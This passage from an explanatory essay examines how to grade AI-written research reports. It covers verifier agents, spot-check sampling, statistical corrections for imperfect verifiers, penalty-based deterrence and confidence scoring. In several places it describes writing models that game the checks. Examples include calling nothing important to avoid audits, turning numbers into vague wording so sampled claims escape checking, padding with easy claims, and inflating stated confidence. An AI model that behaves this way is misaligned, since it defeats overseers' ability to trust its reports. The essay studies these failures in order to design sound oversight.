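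Auditing a quarter of the disputes gave about half of the total improvement, and auditing half gave about four-fifths. The full procedure's three audits together took only about half as much expert time as the first pass. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at auditing verdicts than at producing them from scratch, and the evidence supports this for experts who have a good model to audit. Models could also do the auditing. In every pairing the researchers tried, one model's verdicts became more accurate after another model audited them.

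### A checker that reads whole documents

The model that challenged the experts in the last two rounds was DeepFact-Eval, a verification agent that Huang and colleagues built. A verifier is a person or program that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Older automatic ones, including SAFE and VeriScore, search the web and judge a claim from the short extracts that a search engine returns. DeepFact-Eval works more like a person doing a literature review:

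1. It reads the whole report to understand the claim in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different angles.
3. It retrieves documents, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can search once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

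A cheaper version checks five or ten related claims together, using the same searches and reading for all of them. All the verifiers in the next table used GPT-4.1. Costs are at December 2025 prices, and the last column multiplies them by 400, the number of claims in the forty-page report from the first section.

| Verifier | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Cost per claim | Cost for 400 claims |
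|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | negligible | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | negligible | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | negligible | negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 86.7% | $0.62 | $248 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 | $72 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 | $84 |
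| DeepFact-Eval, five at a time | 77.9% | 88.2% | $0.30 | $120 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 | $464 |

This test also has a misleading baseline, but here it favours accepting claims rather than rejecting them. Counting both planted and natural errors, about 41% of the test claims were unsupported, so a verifier that accepted everything would score about 59%. None of the four older methods beat that. They rejected too many true claims, partly because the evidence for a technical sentence is rarely in a search extract. The scoring also lowered their results, because they split sentences into smaller claims and a whole sentence failed if any one of its claims did. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly everything.

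DeepFact-Eval had some advantage on this test, because its own challenges had helped to revise the labels. But it also agreed with other researchers' labels 85% of the time on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82% on Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers. After re-examining the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised the estimated accuracies to 94.7% and 93.0%. They did not re-examine the agreements, so they would have missed any claims that both the agent and the label got wrong. On ExpertQA, which contains experts' questions and AI answers, the agent disagreed with 45% of the labels. Experts judged 30 of those disagreements without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28.

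The agent's remaining mistakes can be subtle. One report said that researchers had proposed training special reward models to judge long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cited paper said this about an earlier study. The expert opened the earlier study and found that the cited paper had described it incorrectly. The study had used existing language models as judges and hadn't trained anything.

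Checking all 400 claims with the agent costs $464, at $1.16 a claim. Paying people to check them would cost $6,000, at half an hour per claim and $30 an hour. But a training run that grades 10,000 such reports would cost $4.64 million at $1.16 a claim, or $840,000 at $0.21. Newer models may be cheaper or better, and replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the agent's accuracy to 87.2%.

Checking claims in groups of ten is cheaper than checking them one at a time, but it misses more errors. Suppose 30 of the 400 claims are false, as in the earlier example. If the error rates from DeepFact's test carried over, the verifier would catch about 23 of the 30 by checking claims one at a time and about 18 by checking them in groups of ten. Either way, it would also reject more than 40 true claims. A developer can correct an estimate of the report's overall accuracy for these mistakes, as the next section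 explains, but someone would still have to work out which rejected claims were false.

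## Choosing which claims to check

Checking every claim in a 400-claim report would cost $464 with the most accurate verifier in the previous section, or take an expert about 200 hours. Most graders will have to settle for a spot check, which means carefully checking a few of the claims.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose 12 of the 400 claims are false and the grader checks 20, picked at random. If $N$ is the number of claims, $K$ the number of false ones and $n$ the number checked, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

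$$P = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The fraction is the number of possible samples that contain only true claims, divided by the number of all possible samples of the same size. Here $P$ is about 46%. If only one claim is false, $P$ is 20/400, or 5%. The table assumes that each claim takes half an hour to check and that the checker never makes a mistake.

| Claims checked | Time | 1 false claim | 12 false claims | 30 false claims |
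|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 hours | 2% | 22% | 47% |
| 20 | 10 hours | 5% | 46% | 80% |
| 59 | 29.5 hours | 15% | 86% | 99% |
| 88 | 44 hours | 22% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If a grader checks 59 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the report's error rate is below 5%. This is because, if 5% of claims were false, the chance that $n$ random checks would all come back clean is about $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. Auditors of company accounts use the same arithmetic and call it discovery sampling. At the same confidence level, 20 clean checks only rule out error rates above about 14%, and eight only rule out rates above about 31%. If one of the 59 claims is false, the grader needs to check 93 in total, with no second error, to reach the same conclusion.

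The number of claims to check, 59, hardly depends on the length of the report. It is 55 for a report with 400 claims and 59 for one with a million. Sampling is therefore much better for measuring a writing system than for grading one report, because the same 59 checks could cover one claim from each of 59 reports.

Checkers also miss errors. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for finding out whether a company that runs a language model for customers is running it honestly, gives the number of checks needed in that case. If a share $\alpha$ of items is bad, each check catches a bad item with probability $d$, and the acceptable chance of missing everything is $\eta$, then

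$$n = \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1 - \alpha d)}$$

The experts in Huang and colleagues' study caught as few as 53% of planted errors. With $d = 0.53$, the 59 checks become 112.

False alarms are harder to deal with. If a verifier wrongly rejects 12% of true claims, roughly the rate for DeepFact-Eval, even a report with no errors would get through 59 checks without a rejection only about one time in 1,900. A grader using such a verifier can't rely on getting no rejections and has to estimate the report's error rate instead.

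### Checking important claims more often

Most of the claims in a purely random sample will be minor details. Suppose a report makes 400 claims, of which 40 are central, and 8 of the central claims are false. A random sample of 20 claims has a 34% chance of including at least one of those 8. If the grader instead picks 10 central claims and 10 minor ones at random, the chance is 92%.

The drawback is that the sample no longer resembles the report. On average, those 10 central claims include two false ones, and most of the time the minor claims in the sample are all true. Two errors in 20 checks looks like an error rate of 10%, when the real rate is 3%. The solution is to count each error as standing for all the claims that had the same chance of selection. If claim $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the claim is false and 0 when it is true, the estimated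 error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{x_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each central claim had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each error found among them counts as four. Each minor claim had a 1 in 36 chance, so each error found there counts as 36. A sample with two central errors and no minor ones gives an estimate of 8 false claims, or 2%. About one sample in nine includes a false minor claim, which raises the estimate to 44 claims, or 11%, if the sample also has two central errors. The average estimate over all possible samples is $2 \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 36 = 12$, which is the true number of false claims.

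An estimate that is right on average can still be useless for a single report. Here the true number of false claims is 12, but the weighted sample's estimate is typically off by about 13, and a purely random sample's by about 15. The weighted sample is better mainly because it finds more of the errors that matter.

Weighted sampling works especially well when the score also weights claims by importance, as in the formula at the end of the section on splitting a report. If a claim's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, the unweighted share of checked claims that turn out false is an unbiased estimate of the weighted error rate. Auditors do the same when they choose invoices in proportion to their value.

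A grader can also give claims that are more likely to be wrong a higher chance of being checked, such as uncited claims or, as in Huang and colleagues' study, claims that an automatic checker flags as doubtful. But every claim should have some chance of being checked, because the estimate would otherwise miss any errors among the excluded claims.

It is also risky to let the writing model influence how likely each claim is to be checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that reports how much each part of a question affected its answer. A verifier tests some of those parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. If the verifier mostly tests the parts that the model called important, the model scores best by calling nothing important, because it then avoids every test. Adding a bonus to the score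 for each verified part instead rewards the model for calling irrelevant parts important. Reserving some of the tests for parts chosen regardless of the report removes the advantage of calling nothing important.

When Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models switched almost completely between hiding and honest reporting as the rule changed. This shows that the models can work out the incentive when someone explains the payoffs, but not that training would teach it to them. Still, if a model writing a research report labels its own claims as central or minor, the grader should give every claim some chance of being checked, whatever its label, because this precaution takes little effort.

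### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

A verifier that checks all 400 claims gives a count of rejected claims, and that count is usually wrong in a predictable way. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and $f$ the share of true claims that it rejects by mistake. The share of all claims that it rejects, $a$, is then

$$a = s\,e + f\,(1-e) \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

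In a report with 400 claims, 30 of them false, a verifier with $s = 77\%$ and $f = 12\%$ (close to DeepFact-Eval's results) rejects on average 23.1 of the false claims and 44.4 of the true ones, or 16.9% of all claims. The formula then gives the share of false claims as (16.9 − 12)/(77 − 12) = 7.5%, or 30 claims.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. Someone first has to measure $s$ and $f$ on claims whose truth is known, and the estimate is very sensitive to $f$ when most claims are true. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 14% instead of 12%, the estimate would fall from 30 false claims to 18.

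This affects which known-answer claims are worth collecting. Lee and colleagues show how to choose, after a small pilot, how many should be true and how many false. With the example's error rates and a very large number of reports, 200 known-answer claims would leave a margin of about ±9 percentage points if split evenly, and about ±7 if 180 were true and 20 false. The hidden set in Huang and colleagues' study had 120 false claims and 23 true ones. That mix is good for measuring how many errors a checker misses, but here it would leave a margin of ±19 points.

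*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction gives unstable estimates when its denominator is small, which happens when the verifier can barely tell true claims from false ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, the older verifier SAFE rejected roughly 78% of false claims but also 59% of true ones, so the formula would multiply any error in the numerator by more than five.

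The estimate can also come out negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a test, so whenever it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected figure fell below zero and the researchers recorded it as zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a worse failure in an AI judge for customer transaction systems, which caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can estimate that number from a count of zero.

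The estimate relies on $s$ and $f$ being the same for the new reports as for the known-answer claims. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make $s$ too high and the estimated error rate too low. Training makes the mismatch worse over time because it changes the kinds of errors the writing model makes.

### Combining cheap checks with expert checks

Another approach is to have an expert check a random sample of the claims the verifier has judged. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The method requires no assumption about how good the predictions are.

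In the simplest version, the grader takes the verifier's rejection rate over the whole report and adjusts it by the difference between the verifier's and the expert's error rates in the sample. Say the verifier rejects 68 of 400 claims, or 17%. An expert then checks 40 random claims and finds that three of the 40 are false, while the verifier had rejected seven. In the sample, the verifier overstated the error rate by four claims in 40, or 10 percentage points. The adjusted estimate for the whole report is therefore 7%, or 28 false claims.

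But with a verifier like this one, the simple form is worse than ignoring the verifier altogether. Using the example's error rates, the typical error of the simple estimate is about 5.2 percentage points, while that of the 40 expert checks alone is 4.0. The verifier's false alarms add more noise than its correct rejections remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the verifier counts:

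$$\hat{e} = \lambda\,\bar{g} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(x_i - \lambda g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the verifier rejects claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar{g}$ is the average of $g_i$ over the whole report, and $x_i$ is the expert's verdict. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the verifier, and setting it to 1 gives the simple form. The best value in this example is about 0.32, which gives an estimate of 7.3% with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

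*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule for estimating how much expert work this saves. When automatic scores far outnumber expert ones, the share of expert checks saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. The verifier in the example has a correlation of 0.46, so it saves about a fifth of the expert's work, whereas a correlation of 0.9 would save about four-fifths. The saving is modest even though the verifier gets most claims right, because only 7.5% of claims are false and so most of its rejections are false alarms.

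Two of the papers seem to disagree about whether a grader should correct the verifier's count or combine it with expert checks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered estimates, which combine the two, vary less than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. On the 40 expert checks above, the correction would have a typical error of roughly eight points. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because it stays unbiased when the share of true claims differs between the known-answer claims and the new reports.

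Both conclusions hold, but in different situations. If an expert can check a fresh random sample of the reports being graded, combining is better. If the grader has only an old set of claims with known answers, only the correction applies, and it depends on the verifier's error rates staying the same.

### Spot checks as deterrence

The checks described so far only measure accuracy. Checks can also change how the model writes, because a penalty for false claims affects every claim that might be checked.

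Suppose a false claim that goes unnoticed raises the report's reward by $g$, perhaps because it makes the argument look stronger. The grader checks each claim with probability $c$, detects a false one with probability $d$, and subtracts a penalty $P$. The false claim doesn't pay if

$$c\,d\,P > g$$

With a 5% chance of a check and an 80% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $25g$. If a detected claim also loses its original gain, the penalty only has to exceed $24g$.

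*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic model of crime like this one to language models. The language model doesn't have to calculate anything for the incentive to work, as with reward hacking.

A writer who makes many false claims is easier to deter than one who makes few. *ReplayAudit* (2026) calculates the penalties needed to deter cheating by a contractor who fine-tunes a language model for a client. If the client checks 10 of 200 items, the penalty must be over 19 times the contractor's total gain when one item is bad, but only 3.38 times when five are bad and 1.45 times when ten are. In a report, a large penalty for any detected error could therefore discourage widespread carelessness while barely discouraging one well-placed false claim.

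#### What penalties do to honest writers

False alarms change the calculation. A true claim now also risks a penalty, with probability $cf$, so what deters a false claim is the difference between the two risks:

$$c\,(d-f)\,P > g$$

If 12% of the true claims checked are wrongly flagged ($f$ = 12%), the penalty for each flagged claim must rise from $25g$ to about $29g$. When 20 of a report's 400 true claims are checked, an average of 2.4 will be wrongly flagged. The report will then lose about $71g$, which equals the gain from 71 undetected lies.

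At the smallest penalty that deters, an honest writer's average loss per true claim is $g f/(d-f)$, which doesn't depend on the check rate $c$. But checking more often with smaller penalties makes losses vary much less between honest reports. Their losses typically vary by about $43g$ around the average at a 5% check rate, and by about $14g$ at 50%.

The loss also gives the writing model a reason to leave out true claims. In the example, any true claim that adds less than about $0.18g$ to the reward is no longer worth including. The model would first drop claims that the verifier tends to reject by mistake, which in a research report may be the new or technical findings the reader most wanted.

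One remedy is to check each rejected claim again before penalizing the report. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, false alarms would fall from 12% to 1.4%, and detection would fall from 80% to 64%. The penalty needed for deterrence would rise to about $32g$, but an honest report would lose about $9g$ instead of $71g$. The real improvement would be smaller, because two language models reading the same misleading page will often make the same mistake. A person could do the second check, since there are only a few rejections per report.

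Checking more often than deterrence requires doesn't help. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants who can fake their qualifications. Once applicants no longer gain from faking, more audits deter no one else and add to the burden on honest applicants.

#### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

In the simple condition, only the product of the check rate and the penalty matters, so a developer might save money by checking rarely and setting huge penalties. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* while training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. A weak reward model normally set the reward for each answer. For a random share of answers, a pair of stronger reward models set the reward instead and applied a penalty if the weak model had scored the answer too high. The researchers kept the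 product of that share and the penalty constant, then measured how often independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training.

| Share of answers audited | Relative size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with severe fines were hardly better than no audits. Wang, Du and colleagues think this is partly because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update, which is how noise harms training. Auditing 5% of answers without fines gave 68.0%, so the fines seem to have helped in addition to the better information from the audits.

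This is the closest experiment to spot-checking a writing model during training, but the auditors were reward models that didn't look up facts. The model was also tiny by current standards. I expect the problem with rare, large fines to carry over because it comes from the arithmetic of the training algorithm, but the best audit rate for research reports could be quite different.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested spot checks on explanations. One GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades along with checkable claims, and another approved or rejected each trade. Checking one randomly chosen type of claim kept bad approvals about as low as checking all four types. However, bad approvals stayed low at every audit rate the researchers tried, so the result provides little evidence about how much checking is needed for deterrence.

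### Giving the checker a reason to check

A developer who pays people or trains a model to check claims has a second incentive problem. In the simplest inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and another player decides whether to break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither can settle on a fixed choice. Inspecting wastes effort if the other player always obeys the rules, but once the inspector stops, the other player gains by breaking them.

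Agarwal and colleagues apply this to a model that solves problems and a second model that audits it. Suppose the auditor earns $R$ for catching a bad answer, pays $k$ for every audit, and loses $F$ for auditing a good answer. With perfect audits, the two are in balance when

$$\text{audit rate} = \frac{g}{P} \qquad\qquad \text{share of good answers} = \frac{R-k}{R+F}$$

The penalty $P$ appears only in the first equation, so doubling it from $25g$ to $50g$ cuts the audit rate from 4% to 2% but leaves the share of good answers unchanged. If $R$, $k$ and $F$ are 10, 1 and 2, that share is 75% at either penalty. A heavier penalty makes cheating rarer at first, but the auditor then finds less to catch and checks less often, so cheating returns to its earlier level.

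Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both models' rewards during training. For a 7-billion-parameter model writing programs, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best alternative.

A simpler solution is for the developer to set the check rate instead of leaving it to the checker. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than the opponent has chances to cheat, when the opponent can count the inspections. If the inspector commits in advance to the right random schedule, the opponent's best response is not to cheat while any inspections remain.

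If an inspector can visit an opponent only once in two days, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability one third and otherwise on the second. But after a first-day visit, the opponent can cheat on the second day without being caught. A grader who reads from page one and stops after 20 checks has the same weakness, because training can teach the model that errors near the end go unpenalized.

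#### Why agreement between graders is not enough

Rewarding graders for agreeing with each other would take less work than checking their grades. Teachers of large classes face this choice when students grade each other's essays. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why rewarding agreement can fail. A student can read an essay carefully or, with much less effort, glance at its length and formatting. If everybody grades by length, they all agree and collect the reward. Under any scheme based only on the students' grades, the teacher can't be sure whether the reward is for careful reading or a quick glance.

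Their alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a random share of the essays. When an essay is one of these, the student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant, and otherwise the student gets a fixed amount. If careful grading costs effort $k$, and earns an average of $y_h$ on a checked essay where lazy grading earns $y_l$, the lowest check rate that makes care worthwhile is

$$p = \frac{k}{y_h - y_l}$$

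For example, suppose students earn 10 points for matching the assistant's grade, careful students match 80% of the time, lazy ones match half the time, and the extra effort of being careful is equivalent to losing one point. Then $p$ is 1/(8 − 5), so the assistant must grade a third of the essays.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for all the standard schemes they considered, rewarding students for agreement on the unchecked essays never reduces the number of spot checks needed and can increase it. When everyone else is grading by length, a student who starts reading carefully loses that reward, so the spot checks have to make up for the loss as well.

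AI graders of research reports could have the same problem. Graders trained to agree with each other could do so by scoring length and citation counts, which all of them can easily see, without opening a source. Claims with known answers can replace the teaching assistant's grades, provided the graders can't tell them apart from the other claims. The proof assumes that the trusted grades are noisy but unbiased, which is optimistic for expert checks of difficult claims.

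### Drawing the sample after submission

A writer who knows which 20 claims the grader will check has an incentive to get those 20 right and neglect the other 380. The grader should therefore freeze the text and the list of claims, then draw the sample with random numbers that the writing model had no access to. *ReplayAudit* uses sealed records for a similar reason, so that the contractor can't tidy up the part of the work that the client asks to see.

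In training, a predictable rule for choosing claims causes problems even if the model never sees it. If the grader always checks sentences with numbers, the model can avoid a check by writing "admissions fell substantially" instead of "admissions fell by 18%". Reinforcement learning can teach it to do this through the rewards alone, and the reports will get vaguer.

Wang, Du and colleagues looked for this kind of evasion. In one condition, they audited an answer only if two weak reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount. Answers just below that threshold were 3.7% more common than expected, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Targeted audits improved results about as much per audit as random ones did, but the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%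 as the model changed, while random audits stayed at the planned rate.

The check rate can be public, as long as nobody can predict which claims will be checked. The deterrence condition assumes that the writer knows the risk.

### Where sampling fails

Random checks work worst when a report's only false claim is a central one. With 20 checks of 400 claims and 80% detection, the chance of catching it is 4%. If the grader can identify ten central claims and checks them all, the chance rises to 80%, with ten checks left for other claims. The penalty should also reflect how much the false claim could raise the report's grade. A false conclusion that impresses the grader may raise the grade far more than a wrong date, so a fixed penalty large enough to deter wrong dates could still be too small to deter false conclusions.

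When errors share a cause, a grader who checks claims from only a few sources is more likely to miss them. Suppose a report draws five claims from each of 80 sources, and the system misread one source so badly that all five of its claims are false. Twenty claims picked at random have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. Checking all five claims from each of four randomly picked sources is quicker, because the grader opens only four documents, but the chance of picking the bad source is only 5%. Similarly, finding no errors in 59 claims from a single report is almost no evidence about the accuracy of the writing system's other reports.

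Once a grader finds one such error, it makes sense to check the other claims from the same source. These checks are a good way to find errors, but they don't belong in the estimate of the error rate, because the grader chose claims that were likely to be wrong.

Errors with a shared cause can also get past the verifier. If a popular web page gives the wrong figure, a verifier that relies on that page will accept every claim based on the figure, however many it checks. The 80% detection rate is then an average over errors the verifier nearly always catches and errors it never catches, and penalties do not deter the second kind.

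Sampling a report's claims can't catch omissions, and penalizing false claims gives systems more reason to leave things out, since omitting something isn't penalized. A grader can spot-check for omissions by sampling from experts' notes like those in DEER, or from documents that the system retrieved but didn't cite. For each note or document sampled, the grader checks whether including it would have changed the report's conclusion.

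## Making the writer supply evidence and confidence

The previous section assumed that a check takes half an hour. Much of that time goes to finding information the writing system already had when it wrote the claim, such as the page a figure came from. In a survey of peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. A developer can require the system to supply, along with the report, the information checkers would otherwise have to find.

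### What the writer can hand over

Take the invented Harland trial again, and the claim that monitors cut hospital admissions among patients over 70 by 18%. Suppose Source A is a 60-page document that never states the percentage. The writer could attach this record to the claim:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quoted passage | "338 admissions in the monitored group and 412 in the control group" |
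| Exact location | Source A, page 41, second paragraph |
| Calculation | (412 − 338) ÷ 412 = 18%, for groups of equal size |
| Fact or inference | Source A reports the two counts. The writer calculated the 18% and inferred that the monitors caused the fall. |
| Importance | Central, because the recommendation depends on it |

Here is a rough estimate of the minutes this saves:

| Step | Without the record | With it |
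|---|---|---|
| Open the source | 3 | 1 |
| Find the figures | 12 | 1 |
| Work out where the 18% came from | 7 | 2 |
| Read around the passage | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 12 |

A grader with four hours can check 20 claims at 12 minutes each, instead of eight at 30 minutes each. If 12 of a report's 400 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one rises from 22% to 46%. The time for reading the text around the passage stays the same, because that is where a grader discovers, for example, that a result applied to only one district.

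Researchers have measured smaller time savings on shorter tasks. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrase than a direct quotation. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the relevant facts cut the time students needed to judge an AI answer from 62 seconds to 47. When participants in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) saw ranked evidence, they read fewer sentences and successfully verified 94% of claims, compared with 74% when they saw an ordinary selection. None of these tasks involved searching a 60-page document, and avoiding that search accounts for most of the time saved in the example.

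The last two items in the record need their own checks, because a writer can gain by mislabelling claims. To test a list of central claims, the grader can read only those claims and ask whether the report's conclusion follows from them. If it doesn't, the list is incomplete. Calling a shaky fact an "inference" shouldn't exempt it from checking. The writer should have to name the facts the inference starts from, so that the grader can check both the facts and the reasoning.

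### GopherCite and quoted evidence

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that was an early attempt to train a model to quote its evidence. GopherCite sent the question to Google, read the results, and wrote a short answer followed by a quotation from one page. The software restricted the quotation to text that appeared on that page, so the model couldn't misquote. People compared pairs of answers, and their choices trained a reward model, which then either picked the best of many attempts or provided the reward in reinforcement learning.

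On 115 factual questions, raters judged 80% of the best version's answers to be both plausible and supported by the quotation, close to the 83.5% for human-written answers. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, its two figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

But supported answers were often untrue. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been harder to support, since few web pages say that the drink doesn't give people wings.

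If a developer required a quotation for every claim in a research report, the writer would struggle to support true claims that no short passage is likely to state. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Claims about what a whole body of research shows are similar, and they are often the reason someone wanted the report. For these, the writer could list the searches it ran and the studies it counted.

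Finding the right passage is still difficult for newer models. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a method for citing exact passages raised a Qwen model's F1 score on that task from 6 to only 24 out of 100, while the model's score for citing the right documents fell from 58 to 49. Short quotations can also leave out context the checker needs. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that a cited sentence may not identify its subject.

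### Scoring stated confidence

The writer can also state how likely each claim is to be true. This tells a grader where to look, provided the stated confidence is honest, so the reward has to make honesty pay. The Brier score does this. It is normally an error, $(q-x)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $x$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Subtracting it from 1 gives a reward:

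$$B = 1 - (q - x)^2$$

If the claim's real chance of being true is $p$, the expected reward is

$$E[B] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The writer's choice of $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. The next table shows the expected reward for a claim with a 70% chance of being true, when unchecked claims receive no reward.

| Stated confidence | If the grader always checks | 20% chance of a check | 5% chance of a check |
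|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.79 | 0.158 | 0.0395 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.0350 |

Honesty gets the highest reward in every column, because a fixed check rate multiplies all the rewards by the same number. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar result for a version of the Brier score designed for language models that state their confidence in text.

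#### When confidence affects the chance of a check

The result no longer holds if the grader uses the stated confidence to decide what to check. Suppose the grader checks 10% of claims stated with at least 90% confidence and 5% of the others. For the same claim, a writer who states its true confidence earns 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.0395 on average, while one who exaggerates and states 90% earns 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075, nearly twice as much.

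The weighting that corrects an uneven sample works here too. The grader divides each checked claim's reward by its chance of being checked, $c(q)$:

$$\text{expected reward} = c(q) \times \frac{E[B]}{c(q)} = E[B]$$

The two options are then worth 0.79 and 0.75 again, so honest reporting earns the higher score. But small chances of choosing a claim make the reward noisy, since a 5% chance multiplies the claim's score by 20. Choosing claims without looking at their stated confidence is simpler.

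The problem remains if the grader subtracts the Brier error as a penalty and gives unchecked claims no penalty, because the writer then benefits from avoiding checks. Under the same check rates, a writer with a claim that is 95% likely to be true would lose less on average by stating 85% confidence.

The verifier's mistakes also distort the writer's incentive. A verifier that rejects 77% of false claims and 12% of true ones will accept a claim that is 95% likely to be true about 85% of the time. The writer therefore does best by stating 85%, the chance that the verifier accepts the claim, rather than the chance that the claim is true.

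#### Easy claims

A writer's confidence levels can be calibrated without being useful. A writer is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims it states with 70% confidence are true. If 70 of a report's 100 claims are true, the writer can label all 100 with 70% confidence and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find the 30 errors. The Brier score penalises this somewhat. On a version where higher is better, this writer would average 0.79, compared with 1 for a writer that knows exactly which claims are false.

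But padding raises this score too. Adding 100 statements that nobody would dispute lifts it from 0.79 to almost 0.90. Vaguer claims also score better, and a false claim labelled with 0% confidence earns full marks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

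One partial solution is to subtract the score that a reader would have earned by guessing before seeing the report. If the reader would have given a claim a probability of $b$ and the writer honestly gives it $p$, the writer's expected gain is $(p-b)^2$. An obvious statement earns almost nothing, while a claim that the reader would have put at 20% and the writer correctly puts at 95% earns 0.56. An obscure, useless detail can earn just as much, so someone still has to judge which claims matter.

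### Training models to state confidence

Another way to stop the writer from choosing easy claims is to have someone else choose the questions. Band, Li and colleagues did this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) when they trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate with 75% confidence".

In the first stage, the small model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model summarised them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, and the small model learned to imitate the summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Like the Brier score, this rewards honest probabilities, but it punishes confident mistakes more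 severely.

Readers, both human and simulated, made much better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with one trained only for factual accuracy, and the trained model's own accuracy was about the same or better. It also did well on biographies, which it hadn't trained on, but Band and colleagues attribute some of its accuracy there to less precise claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it called the details of his career unclear and then said it was "certain" that he had profoundly influenced Formula 1 cars, which is an easy claim in the sense above.

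In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. For Llama-3-8B, this cut the Brier error on biographies from 0.21 to about 0.10. By design, the confidence reward didn't penalize false statements that the model gave low confidence. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informativeness and found that the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

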